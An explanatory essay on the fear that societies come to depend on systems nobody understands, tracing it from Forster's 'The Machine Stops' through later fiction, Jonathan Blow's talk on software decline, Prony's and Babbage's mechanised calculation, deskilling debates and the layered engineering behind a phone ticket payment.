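# Mechanised knowledge work and the risk that nobody understands the systems a society depends on

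## What is the fear, and how did Forster and later writers describe it?

Industrial societies run on systems that few of their users could explain, such as electricity grids, water treatment works, payment networks and the software that controls them all. Mechanised knowledge work, meaning mental work that people have broken into routines and handed to machines, adds more such systems and takes over some of the thinking that people once did to keep them running. Since at least the early twentieth century, writers have feared that a society could come to depend for its survival on machinery that nobody understands any longer, and that the machinery will one day break and nobody will be able to mend it.

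The classic account of this fear is "The Machine Stops", a short story by the English novelist E. M. Forster. It appeared in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909 and again in his collection *The Eternal Moment, and Other Stories* (1928). Forster set out a chain of causes in some detail, and readers can check each link against real societies. The story is not evidence that a collapse is likely, because Forster chose what breaks and when.

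### A reply to Wells

Forster was answering H. G. Wells, who was famous for predicting a planned, scientific future. In the introduction to his *Collected Short Stories*, quoted in LitCharts' *The Machine Stops*, he called the story "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H.G. Wells". Critics disagree about which book he meant. Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, picks *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), while LitCharts allows for either *The Time Machine* or *A Modern Utopia* (1905). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Forster, E M* names only *A Modern Utopia*. So does Flaherty (2020), in *'The Machine Stops'*, who argues that Forster parodied the book at almost every level, including its policies on euthanasia, expulsion and the family. *A Modern Utopia* seems the best candidate, since "heaven" is an unlikely description of *The Time Machine*, in which one branch of humanity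 eats the other.

According to Flaherty, Wells had suggested making a society function like a machine, and Forster thought him a poor judge of unintended consequences. Forster thought such a scheme would increase the pain and anxiety it was meant to limit, and make citizens credulous instead of more intelligent.

### How the Machine fails

In Forster's future, people live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room. A worldwide Machine supplies air, food, medicine, music and conversation by screen. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, is content with this life. Her son Kuno secretly strengthens his arms, climbs out through a ventilation shaft left by the original builders, and sees a woman living in the open air. The Mending Apparatus, a set of automatic repair machines shaped like long white worms, closes the hole he made and drags him back.

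At this stage the Mending Apparatus works very well, sealing the breach within the day, apparently without human help. So people get no practice in repair and have no reason to notice that they couldn't do it. Forster hints that they can no longer change the Machine either. Vashti dislikes her bed, but every bed in the world has the same dimensions, and a second size would require vast alterations. Air-ships fly empty because continuing the service is easier than stopping it.

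In the third part of the story, set some years later, Forster writes that the more expert workers on the Machine become in their own jobs, the less they know about their neighbours' jobs, and that there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". The designers, whom Forster calls the master brains, are dead. They left full directions, but each successor has mastered only a portion of them. Forster mentions nobody whose job is to fit the portions together. The Central Committee nominally governs, but it only announces changes that some anonymous pressure has already made inevitable.

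People have also stopped checking what they believe. The Committee abolishes the respirators people need to visit the surface, and the few lecturers who relied on them find that they can compile a lecture on the sea from earlier ones. One celebrated speaker warns his audience against first-hand ideas and advises them to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of eight earlier minds, each reporting what the one before had thought. If an error enters such a chain, nobody later in it can catch it. Vashti, for instance, is sure that no higher life survives on the surface, because no air-ship has detected any, although Kuno has already pointed out that nobody ever looks out of the air-ships.

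Then things begin to go wrong. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her recorded symphonies and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a remedy "shortly". She threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that complaints reach it only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which also refuses to say whether anyone else has complained. A friend of hers keeps hearing a jarring noise and cannot tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside the head. Each person knows about one or two faults, and the only body that could add them up does not share the total and may not have one.

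People adapt to the faults. Vashti comes to hear the sigh as part of the melody. Everybody complains bitterly about the stinking bath water, the mouldy artificial fruit and the poetry machine's bad rhymes, then forgets about them.

Nobody can adapt to going without sleep, though, and Forster dates the collapse of humanity from the day the beds fail to appear. People suspect a saboteur. The Committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. A lecturer tells his listeners to wait patiently until it recovers. It has to recover by itself because the society no longer has anyone who can repair it.

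In Forster's story, nobody proposes that people learn how the Machine works until the light has dimmed and the air has turned foul. Amid talk of emergency measures, somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. The request is absurd, because they live on the other side of the world from the equipment, have never repaired anything, and would have to take any lessons over the failing network. Soon afterwards the communication system fails everywhere without warning. Vashti's door still opens because it hangs on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station. People are dying in the tunnel outside, and she and Kuno die there together. Kuno's last hope is for the Homeless, the outcasts who survive on the surface without the Machine.

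### What Forster leaves unexplained

Nobody in the story finds out why the Machine stopped. Forster mentions a power station failing in France but does not mention a worn part, a lack of fuel or a botched repair, so anyone using the story as a case study in maintenance has to supply the technical details. Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, calls Forster vague on these details. She also argues that once Kuno has told the story of his escape, the Machine's fate is marginal to the main interest, which is a way of life that makes human beings recoil from everything human.

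Forster's characters weep chiefly for "the sin against the body", the centuries in which people let their muscles and senses waste away. Kuno's first complaint is that he can see his mother only through a screen. Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, accordingly reads the story as a defence of physical contact against contact through machinery. The law professor Daniel Solove takes a similar line in his essay on AI, *A Century Ago, E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" Predicted How AI and…*, which focuses on isolation and second-hand information and does not mention lost repair skills.

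Readers have tended to find in Forster's story whatever worried them at the time. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, lists screen culture in 1966, when the BBC filmed the story, then virtual reality and the Web in the 1990s, gated communities in 2001, the limits of globalisation, the pandemic lockdowns and climate change. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the story to warn about what people lose by delegating to AI. Reading it as a story about knowledge and repair also reflects a worry of its time. That reading is partial, though most of the story's third part supports it.

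Jonsson and Seegert both object to the moral that Forster himself drew. His narrator compares technology to a garment, which was fine as long as people could take it off at will. Seegert replies that people have never been able to do without it. Humans lost their fur and claws partly because clothing and tools replaced them, so they have always needed culture to survive. Jonsson makes the same point with the control of fire, and adds that even Robinson Crusoe fetched tools from his shipwreck. They seem to be right, so dependence on tools cannot be what makes the Machine alarming. Jonsson faults its inflexibility, because the Machine shuts out the surrounding world and so removes any chance of adapting when something changes. This is a better reason for the fear. Hardly anyone could live without the systems around them, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone could repair or change those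 systems.

### Four conditions that the fear runs together

Even the third part of the story mixes several conditions that come apart in ordinary life:

1. Most people do not understand a system. Few owners of a refrigerator could explain how it moves heat out of the cabinet. A repairer in the next street can, and the milk stays cold.
2. No single person understands all of a system. The chemist who formulates a car's tyres could not write its engine software, and the programmer knows nothing about rubber. Every part of the car still has somebody who understands it.
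3. Nobody understands some component. An office works out its wages with a spreadsheet whose author left years ago. The totals come out right, and none of the remaining staff can say how.
4. Nobody can repair the system. A heating controller fails after its manufacturer has closed, and no one makes the chip any more. An electrician may know exactly what is wrong with it.

These problems are mostly independent of one another, although if nobody understands the wages spreadsheet, then nobody understands the whole payroll. A car maker with an expert for every part can carry on for decades without anyone who understands the entire car. Someone who understands a system may still be unable to repair it, as the heating controller shows, because repair also takes parts, tools and time. People also routinely repair things they don't understand, by swapping a part or switching the thing off and on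 again.

Forster's famous sentence about the monster describes a fairly mild state of affairs, a division of expertise in which each specialist understands one part of a system and relies on others for the rest. People in the story die because they have lost repair capacity, the ability to restore a system after it fails, including when their usual tools have failed with it. Forster needs several steps to get from one to the other: automatic repair leaves people without practice, nobody adds up the complaints, nobody checks received ideas, and users get used to decay. Most of the real disagreement is about these steps. Someone who thinks divided understanding is harmless can accept the famous sentence and deny that the rest must follow.

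The difference is easy to miss. *The danger of the Black Box* (2019), a New Statesman leading article about AI, covers three of the four conditions in a few paragraphs. It begins with the fact that most people can explain little of the technology around them, turns to AI systems whose own engineers cannot explain how they reach their conclusions, and ends by quoting Forster on the monster. An AI model that no engineer can explain is a component that nobody understands, which is worse than anything in the quoted sentence, where each worker at least knows his own duties. If nobody available can repair the component either, it is an orphaned component, like the wages spreadsheet once it gives wrong totals and nobody can find the fault.

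### Know-how, know-why and tacit knowledge

"Understanding" can mean know-how, the ability to make, run or repair something. It can also mean know-why, the knowledge of why a technique works, which lets people adapt it when conditions change.

A baker who follows a good recipe for bread has know-how. If she moves to a town high in the mountains, the same recipe produces a loaf that rises too fast and then collapses, because gas in the dough expands more in thin air. A baker who knows why dough rises will cut the yeast or shorten the rising time. One who has only the recipe must find the change by trial and error, which may well work but will waste some flour.

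In Forster's story, every room holds a copy of the Book of the Machine, with instructions on which button to press if the occupant is hot, cold or at a loss for a word, and apparently no reasons. Jonsson calls it an incomplete survival handbook. Such a handbook is useful enough as long as people have other sources of information, but fatal once they treat it as complete. According to the Book, nobody can leave without a permit. Kuno, who is about the only character to use any know-why, reasons that the cities date from a time when workmen still breathed the outer air, so the builders must have had ventilation shafts, and he finds one.

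Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully put into words and pass on mainly by practising together. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularised the term in the 1950s and 1960s, said that we can know more than we can tell. A baker, for example, knows by touch when to stop kneading. She can tell an apprentice to stop when the dough is smooth and springy, but he learns what she means by "springy" by kneading it himself with her beside him.

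The master brains' full directions might have failed their successors by leaving out tacit knowledge, although Forster does not give this reason. Directions contain only what their authors could put into words and thought worth writing down. Once everyone who worked with the authors has died, a reader has nobody to ask about the rest. Patient people with good instructions and room to fail can sometimes work out the missing part again, and the history of lost techniques includes both successes and failures.

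### What later writers added

Later writers of science fiction kept the idea of a society that cannot look after its own technology, and changed the reason.

Isaac Asimov wrote most of the stories in *Foundation* (1951) during the 1940s. In them, a galactic empire is decaying, and a colony of scientists at its edge, the Foundation, still has nuclear power after its neighbours have lost it. The Foundation gives the neighbours power stations and trains local priests to run them. The priests sincerely believe in the religion and learn the procedures as ritual, so they can run the stations without understanding why they work. The Foundation keeps the explanation to itself because its neighbours' ignorance protects it, and when a neighbouring kingdom attacks, the priests shut down the power. Inside the old empire, nobody planned the ignorance. A hereditary caste tends giant generators that have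 run by themselves for generations, and would be helpless if a single tube burned out. An imperial nobleman practises archaeology by weighing old authorities against each other and sees no point in visiting a site, a preference for second-hand ideas that he shares with Forster's lecturer.

In Asimov's *The Feeling of Power* (1958), computers do every calculation, design their own successors and never fail, so nobody misses arithmetic or remembers that people could once multiply on paper. Myron Aub, a low-ranking technician, works out the method again by studying the machines, and a senior programmer shows him off to a general and a congressman. Asimov was more optimistic than Forster about recovering lost knowledge, since a curious person in his story can relearn the method from the machines that use it. He was less optimistic about what people would do next, because the military sees a chance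 to replace the expensive computers in its missiles with cheap human pilots who can calculate, and Aub kills himself.

Walter M. Miller Jr.'s *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959) is about a society that has kept some scientific texts but lost the knowledge needed to understand them. After a nuclear war, mobs kill the educated and burn their books, and an order of monks rescues scraps of science by copying them. Brother Francis spends years on an illuminated copy of a circuit blueprint that he cannot read. He realises only after much study that the white-on-blue colouring was an accident of the old printing process, and that he need not use up ink reproducing it. A copyist who doesn't understand a document can't tell which of its features matter, so it is safest to copy them all. Centuries later, another monk uses the preserved texts and the theories of a scholar of his own day to build a working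 electric lamp. Miller evidently had more faith in written instructions than Forster did, though the recovered science in his novel leads to a second nuclear war.

Paolo Bacigalupi's "Pump Six" (2008) is the closest of these stories to everyday maintenance. Travis Alvarez looks after the ageing sewage pumps of a future New York. When one fails, he discovers that its manufacturer no longer exists. He goes to Columbia University for help and finds the engineering school closed and the students incapable of much. Pollution has dulled nearly everyone's mind. Bacigalupi adds to the theme a decay that damages the people who would have to reverse it. In Forster, a determined population could presumably have relearned the directions given a few decades. Travis tries to teach himself from old textbooks, which few others in the city would think of doing.

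### The same argument about real software

In a talk to game developers in Moscow in May 2019, the American game designer Jonathan Blow argued that software is in decline, that ever faster hardware hides the decline, and that a civilisation which puts software into everything should be worried (*Transcript of Preventing the collapse of civilization*, 2021).

Blow opened with the American space programme, which reached the Moon and then declined for decades. He then discussed techniques that ancient societies lost, before telling a more recent story about know-why. The engineer Bob Colwell, later Intel's chief microprocessor architect, was working at a start-up called Multiflow and could not get other companies' chips to work reliably. He took a list of faulty parts to Texas Instruments, where staff agreed with it and added more. Other manufacturers' chips were just as bad, so Colwell asked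 how a whole industry could have failed at the same time. He learned that experienced designers had made the first generation of these chips, but people straight out of school had made the next. The newcomers knew how to design a chip, but when the packaging changed, they "didn't know to ask" how it would affect inductive spikes, the bursts of voltage that occur when a current changes quickly.

The story is also evidence against Blow's larger claim. Chips went on to improve enormously, and Blow himself relies on that improvement to explain why nobody notices the decline in software. The chip industry evidently recovered whatever its older designers had failed to hand down.

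Blow's evidence for the decline itself is weak. For a few days he took a screenshot whenever a program went wrong. His text editor reloaded half a file, Gmail squeezed his reply into a column three characters wide, a visa website would not accept a corrected phone number, and in his hotel the air conditioning sometimes made the telephone ring. He also observed that vendors no longer boast of "five nines", which means being available 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. His examples show that software in 2019 had a lot of bugs, but he has no similar record from 1999 to show that there were fewer then. His comparison of programmers' productivity is also weak. He divides the number of new features on Twitter and Facebook by the number of engineers, gets almost nothing, and contrasts this with Ken Thompson, who wrote the first version of the Unix operating system in three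 weeks. Thompson did not have to serve hundreds of millions of people at once, and users don't see most of the work that requires.

Blow is more convincing on how people respond to bugs. He says they no longer expect software to work and just restart it, more or less as Vashti did with her symphonies. Programmers tell him they could write robust software if customers would pay for it. He wonders how they know, since the industry has not done it for decades.

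The better half of the talk is about abstraction layers, which let people use part of a system through a stated interface without knowing how it works inside. Blow agrees that these layers save effort, and he doesn't want to return to writing everything in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. But he complains that programmers overlook how people who don't work at the lower level lose the ability to do so, or never acquire it.

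His example is the game engine, the underlying code that handles tasks such as drawing the scene. Many studios now build on one of two ready-made engines, Unity and Unreal. The companies that make them hired their staff from an industry where many studios wrote their own engines. If every studio switches to a ready-made engine, people will no longer learn to write engines in the ordinary course of work, and the engine companies will be recruiting people who have only ever used them. At some point there will be too few people to build a competing engine, and later, Blow suggests, perhaps too few to maintain the existing ones.

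Forster describes nothing quite like this. The division of expertise starts out sound, with an expert for every part, but it then eliminates the jobs in which those experts learned their trade. An obvious objection is that engine companies have money and a strong motive to train their own staff. Few people build jet engines at home, yet nobody worries that this will cause a shortage of jet-engine designers. Blow addresses this only briefly, saying that such training takes a long time and that the quality of recruits may fall.

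Blow also argues that an organisation can sustain less complexity over generations than its best people can cope with today, because a gifted engineer who understands a very complicated system can pass on only some of that understanding when he quits. He adds that as a system grows more complex, each person knows a smaller share of it, and more of what they know is trivia. His example is a setting in Unity that fixes a display fault until, for no known reason, it switches itself off again. Knowing about the setting doesn't help with any other program, and that knowledge will be useless when the next version of Unity comes out.

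Blow imagines countries cutting each other off from the internet after cyberattacks, or China keeping its processors for itself. He does not claim that any single shock would bring civilisation down, but he asks how a society would cope when almost nobody in it knows what happens inside a processor. He compares this with the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean, where only a small elite could read and write, and the skill did not survive the disruption. There are still a great many chip engineers, however, and the comparison does not show how many would be enough. Blow proposes simplifying everything, from hardware and operating systems to the code that individual programmers write. He used to think of game developers as something like Asimov's Foundation, a group that would still know how computers worked after the rest of software had collapsed and could pass the knowledge back.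 By 2019 he was no longer sure that there would be enough of them.

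## How was mental work divided and mechanised before AI?

Most of the knowledge in Blow's examples was lost without anyone noticing. Employers have also deliberately made jobs require less understanding, because people who don't need to understand their task are quicker to train and cheaper to hire. They did this with mental work long before working computers existed.

### Making logarithms like pins

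In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who ran the French land survey, had to produce a new set of mathematical tables. The revolutionary government was introducing the metric system, which divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 and made the old trigonometric tables useless. It also wanted logarithms for every whole number up to 200,000. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and astronomers, surveyors and navigators looked them up in printed books. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an 1824 address, Prony recalled that he could not have hoped to live long enough to finish the job by the old methods. Then he found Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, opened it at the chapter on how pin-makers divide their labour, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

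Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed some of the first calculating machines, made the scheme famous. His *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) described three groups of workers. Five or six of the best mathematicians in France chose formulas that many people could work through at once in simple steps. Seven or eight algebraists put numbers into the formulas, handed out starting values and checked the results. Between sixty and eighty clerks did the rest, using only addition and subtraction.

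They could do so because of the method of differences, which Babbage explained with the square numbers:

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | |
| 5 | 25 | | |

Each first difference is the gap between one square and the next, and each second difference is the gap between neighbouring first differences. The second difference is always 2. A clerk who has the numbers 25, 9 and 2 can continue the table: 9 + 2 = 11, and 25 + 11 = 36, which is 6 squared. Then 11 + 2 = 13, and 36 + 13 = 49. The clerk never multiplies anything and doesn't need to know what a square is.

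The differences between successive logarithms never become constant. But after several rounds of taking differences of differences, the results change so slowly that they can safely be treated as constant over a short stretch. Babbage reported in an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy that the algebraists calculated new starting values every 200 entries and the clerks filled the gaps. Prony estimated that at most 1% of the numbers came directly from formulas.

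With this method, a small mistake can grow with every line. If the clerk writes 10 instead of 11, the next squares come out as 35, 47, 61, 77 and 95 instead of 36, 49, 64, 81 and 100. Somebody who doesn't know that these are meant to be squares won't notice, but an algebraist who has separately worked out that the tenth entry should be 100 will see at once that the page is wrong. Prony's office also did every calculation twice and compared the results. The clerks could produce reliable tables without understanding them only because somebody else understood them and had set up the checks.

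### From clerks to an engine

Babbage said that nine-tenths of the clerks knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. Prony had said, more rudely, that the sheets with the fewest errors came from people of the most limited intelligence, who led an almost automatic existence. Neither man gave figures for the errors. If they were right, perhaps the better-educated clerks got bored or took shortcuts.

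Babbage saw the clerks' accuracy as a reason to think that a machine could do their job. If people add at least as well without knowing the purpose of the sum, then adding doesn't require that knowledge, and wheels and levers can do it. A chapter of his memoirs, *Difference Engine No. I*, dates his first idea for such a machine to 1812, so the clerks probably gave him his best argument for the engine rather than the idea itself. In the letter to Davy, he calculated that an engine would reduce Prony's ninety-six workers to twelve. It would replace the clerks, and one or two mathematicians would be enough because the formulas already existed. The algebraists would stay, since somebody had to give the engine its starting numbers. Babbage never finished a full-sized engine.

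The French project was also less successful than he believed. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, found from the archives that eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators did the main phase of the work, which ended in March 1795. The staff then found errors, recalculated the great tables, and did not finish checking until early 1798. Nobody ever published the full tables. The office printed a thousand copies of a shortened version and offered them free, but only one person took a copy. Peaucelle calls the project a failure that Prony concealed with great skill.

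Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, cites a report from 1795 that also mentions fifteen computers, so Babbage's sixty to eighty clerks look doubtful. Roegel adds that the supposedly simple procedure left a great deal unspecified, which Prony and his colleagues probably realised too late. Even for addition, somebody has to decide how to round the last digit. So Prony's tables are poor evidence that ignorant workers are more accurate. Babbage's principle does hold for modern processors, however, which add without any understanding of what the numbers are for and almost never get a sum wrong.

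### Paying for no more skill than the job needs

Babbage thought that the main advantage of dividing labour, which Adam Smith had missed, was that an employer could pay for only the skill each step required. Smith had pointed to the skill workers gain from practice, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the invention of machines. In an English pin workshop, a man who coated the pins with tin earned about six shillings a day, and a boy who helped to make the heads earned fourpence-halfpenny. If the six-shilling man did every step, the pins would cost over three and a half times as much to make, even if he worked as fast as the ten specialists did. Likewise, it would be a waste to pay an accomplished mathematician to add up columns of figures.

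Babbage also noticed that dividing work in this way limits what each worker knows. Witnesses told a House of Commons committee that watchmaking had 102 branches, and that an apprentice learned only his master's branch. The watch-finisher, who put the parts together, was the only one of the 102 who could work in any other department. The watch trade would have struggled without him, and Forster's Machine has no one in an equivalent role.

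### Human computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the word "computer" usually meant a person. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, describes these workers in observatories, government offices and railways. Edwin Dunkin became a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, at seventeen. On his first day, he sat on a high chair for twelve hours, filling in a printed form that broke the calculation of Mercury's position into steps. But the young computers also took turns observing the sky, and Dunkin eventually became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

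Around 1930 the office that produced the *Nautical Almanac*, the British government's tables for navigators, brought in calculating machines. Previously the superintendent, Leslie Comrie, could tell one man to "do the Moon Transit" and expect copy ready for the printer four or five months later. With the machines, six or seven people did the same job, following 100 to 120 sets of instructions. The machine operators were unmarried women, whom the office could hire cheaply. Comrie estimated that preparing the work for them now made up 20 or 30% of the whole calculation. He also gave two of the women three months of private tuition each. Even so, Daston says, the new methods were at least 20% cheaper.

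So producing the *Almanac* took at least as much understanding as before, but that understanding had moved from the man who calculated the Moon's positions to Comrie, who wrote the instructions. If Comrie had fallen ill, his operators would have been less able than their predecessors to work out what to do next.

The machines didn't spare operators much effort, even when the job no longer required them to understand it. French psychologists who studied railway clerks in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each machine calculation and found that the operator had to check her machine constantly. Georges Bolle, the head of accounting at one French railway, was an enthusiast for mechanisation whose motto was "First organize, then mechanize". But he thought that people could punch cards for at most six and a half hours a day, and for only fourteen days in a row each month.

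Dunkin had learned his profession partly by doing its dullest work, but the women at the *Almanac* had less chance to do so. In 1931 the superintendent saw no reason why women should not become assistants, but he recommended keeping the top two posts for men, especially since machines now did most of the calculation. Blow has a similar worry about game engines, that a change in the work removes the job in which people used to learn it. Astronomy did not run out of astronomers, though, because universities could train them.

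### Taylor and the planning department

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, made it a principle to separate planning from doing. In *Shop Management* (1903) he wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and moved to a planning department. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) he said managers should collect the workmen's traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules and formulas. Each man would then receive written instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

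Taylor's most impressive example is metal-cutting. A machinist at a lathe had to decide, mostly from experience, how fast to run it and how deep to cut. Taylor and his colleagues experimented on and off for about twenty-six years, identified twelve variables that affect the answer, and built slide rules that combined them. Taylor boasted that any good mechanic could now solve the problem in half a minute, whether or not he understood mathematics.

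The slide rules contained more than the machinists' old know-how, because no machinist had known how all twelve variables interact. The experiments created new knowledge, and the planning department kept it. Taylor openly said he wanted it there partly because he believed that workers deliberately went slowly, and that managers couldn't prove it because they didn't know how long a job ought to take.

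### Braverman's deskilling thesis

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine or a new division of labour has taken over the task. The best-known theory of it comes from Harry Braverman, an American who had trained as a coppersmith. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that work under capitalism normally tends towards deskilling.

He starts from the fact that an employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work. How much work the employer gets depends on who controls the job, and a craftsman who alone knows how to do it has a good deal of control. So managers have a motive to learn the craft themselves, separate "conception" from "execution", and use their monopoly of knowledge to direct each step. Babbage's point about wages gives them a further motive. A few planners and engineers become more skilled, while most workers understand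 less and less of an increasingly scientific process.

Braverman thought the same was happening in offices. The old bookkeeper had known the firm's affairs, while each worker in a mechanised office handled one operation. He attributed this division of work to employers' choices rather than to the machines. For example, machine tools that run from a coded program appeared in the 1950s, and a machinist could have learned to write the programs. Employers generally gave that job to separate staff, he argued, because a programmer and a less skilled operator cost less than a machinist who did both.

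### The evidence against him

The motive Braverman described was real, but it does not show that most jobs lost skill. The sociologist Paul Attewell reviewed the debate in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) and concluded that the evidence did not support deskilling as a general trend. Managers often care more about quality or new products than about control, and workers resist. An industry may also simplify some jobs while hiring more people for difficult ones. Kenneth Spenner had already found in *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983) that case studies of single workplaces often showed lost skill, while studies of the whole economy showed little change or a slight rise. Researchers may have picked workplaces where something dramatic was happening.

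Later research found a similar pattern with computers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found that computers in the United States had mainly replaced routine tasks, while work requiring problem-solving and communication had grown. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, though not all of the new titles were for skilled jobs.

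All of this depends on measuring skill, which is hard. Years of schooling may show only that employers have become choosier. Pay reflects bargaining power as well as ability. The *Almanac*, for example, could hire women cheaply for work that took months to learn. Braverman complained that American statisticians classed most machine operators as semi-skilled and farm labourers as unskilled. The official figures therefore showed a gain in skill when a farmhand who could plough, mend a fence and look after animals moved to an assembly-line job he learned in a few weeks.

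Braverman seems to have been wrong that work became less skilled on average, but right about many particular jobs. Those jobs matter more than the average when asking whether anybody can still run or repair a system. A country's average worker may be better educated than ever even if the last person who could explain a payroll system has just retired. Measured skill loss among people who use automation is a separate question, and the experiments on it are better.

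### Automating and informating

Shoshana Zuboff studied paper mills, banks and insurance offices as computers arrived in the 1980s, and thought the outcome was partly open. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she pointed out that a computer can automate a task, as a plain mechanical device does, and also produce a record of it. She used the word "informate" for making the process visible in this way to the people who run it.

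Operators in the mills had judged pulp by sight, touch and smell, relying on tacit knowledge. After computerisation they sat in a control room and read numbers. If an employer gives an operator only an alarm and a button, the operator loses his old know-how and gains no new understanding. But the same computer can show him how temperature, chemicals and pulp quality move together. With some training in the chemistry, he may come to understand why a batch goes wrong, which he could not have learned from handling the pulp. He then depends on the sensors, however, and if he has never handled pulp he may not realise that one of them is faulty.

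Zuboff found that many managers were reluctant to informate. Operators who could interpret the data could also question decisions that managers regarded as their own, and some managers preferred to use the data to watch the operators. Training operators also costs money. On Babbage's principle, an employer should buy only the skill that a job needs, but that depends on what the job is taken to include. Running a mill on an ordinary day may take very little understanding. Restarting it after the control system fails takes much more, and the employer has to pay for that knowledge all year even if it is used only once.

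## Does anybody understand a modern engineering system as a whole?

An experienced operator in a paper mill of the kind Zuboff studied could walk from one end of the process to the other. Most modern systems are too big for that. Suppose a passenger buys a train ticket on her phone and the payment goes through in about two seconds. In that time she relies on several industries, and hardly anyone who works in one of them could do a day's work in another.

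### A train ticket, from the screen to the power station

The train company's app does very little of the payment processing itself. A few lines of its code pass the amount and the card details to a payment company, which sends a message through a card network such as Visa to the passenger's bank. The bank approves or refuses the payment. If it approves, the money moves between the banks later, usually within a few days.

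A thief could otherwise read these messages in transit, so the app encrypts them using a library, which is ready-made code that many programs share. A developer can rely on such a library for years without learning the mathematics behind it, and she would be unwise to write her own.

The phone's operating system shares the processor and memory among dozens of programs and passes the encrypted message to the radio. Android phones use the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and its developers keep a long file that lists who maintains each part.

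The radio sends the message to a mast in small packets, and machines called routers pass each packet from one to the next towards its destination. No router stores the whole route, and the basic internet protocol doesn't guarantee that a packet will arrive. Software at the two ends detects missing packets and resends them. The message ends up in a data centre, a warehouse of servers with its own cooling, batteries and diesel generators. With thousands of machines in one building, some disk is always failing, so the software keeps several copies of anything important.

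The servers and the phone contain processors with billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Engineers use a specialised language to describe what a circuit should do, and design software works out where each transistor and wire goes. The company that designs a chip often owns no factory and sends the layout to a chip maker such as TSMC in Taiwan. Making the chip takes around three months and more than a thousand steps.

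The chip maker prints the finest circuit patterns with light, using a lithography machine. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Inside, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light. ASML buys the laser from one German firm and the mirrors from another, so even this machine takes more than one company to build.

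Everything described so far needs electricity. Grid operators match supply to demand from second to second. They know the two match when the current alternates at a steady 50 cycles a second, or 60 in North America.

| Layer | Who understands it | What they can ignore | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | The train company's developers | How banks settle their debts | The payment company's replies |
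| Libraries | Cryptographers and the library's maintainers | What the messages are about | That no one has found a quick way to break the cipher |
| Operating system | Kernel developers, each for one part | What the apps are for | That the processor behaves as its manual describes |
| Network | Network engineers | What the packets contain | The routes that other companies' routers announce |
| Data centre | Server and building engineers | What the servers calculate | Manufacturers' failure rates, fuel deliveries |
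| Processor design | Chip architects and circuit designers | The chemistry of chip-making | The design software and the chip maker's data on its transistors |
| Fabrication | Process engineers, each for a few steps | What the chip will do | The purity of the chemicals, the accuracy of the lithography |
| Lithography | Engineers at ASML and its suppliers | Which circuit the machine prints | That each supplier's parts meet the specification |
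| Electric power | Grid and power-station engineers | What customers do with the power | Demand forecasts and the control room's computers |

The layers depend on each other in a loop, because the grid in the bottom row has a control room that runs on software, networks and chips. An expert who understands her own layer perfectly may therefore still need most of the others to be working before she can repair it.

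One component, the bank's fraud model, doesn't fit the table. Before approving the payment, the bank will probably run it through this software, which has learned from millions of past payments what a suspicious one looks like. The bank's engineers know how they trained the model and how often it is wrong, but if it blocks the payment for this particular ticket, they may be unable to explain why.

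Whether anyone understands the rest as a whole depends on how much detail understanding requires. The psychologist Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that completely understanding anything would require knowing every variable and condition involved. Nobody understands even a tin-opener by that standard. But plenty of people understand the ticket payment in outline. Software companies like to ask job applicants what happens when someone types in a web address and presses Enter, and a good computer science graduate can give an answer much like the one above. She couldn't repair most of the layers, but she would know whom to call, a little like Babbage's watch-finisher.

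### Information hiding

Engineers divide systems this way on purpose. The computer scientist David Parnas explained the principle in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), using a small program that makes an index. The program reads lines of text, rotates each line so that every word in turn comes first, and sorts the results alphabetically.

The obvious plan is to give each step its own module, with one to read the lines, another to rotate them, another to sort them and another to print them. Each module's programmer then has to know how the text is laid out in the computer's memory. If somebody later finds a more compact layout, every module has to change.

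Parnas instead drew the boundaries around decisions that were likely to change. In his version, one module stores the text, and only its programmer knows how. Other modules can get at the text only through an interface, a fixed set of requests such as one for the third character of the second word of line five. If the storage layout changes, only that programmer has to rewrite anything. Parnas called this information hiding, and good abstraction layers depend on it.

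Parnas thus wanted programmers to know less about one another's modules, because a programmer who knows a module's layout will eventually write code that depends on it. This ignorance keeps a system easy to change, whereas Forster treats specialists' ignorance of their neighbours' jobs as a symptom of decay. By Parnas's standard, Forster's Machine is badly designed because its beds cannot be altered.

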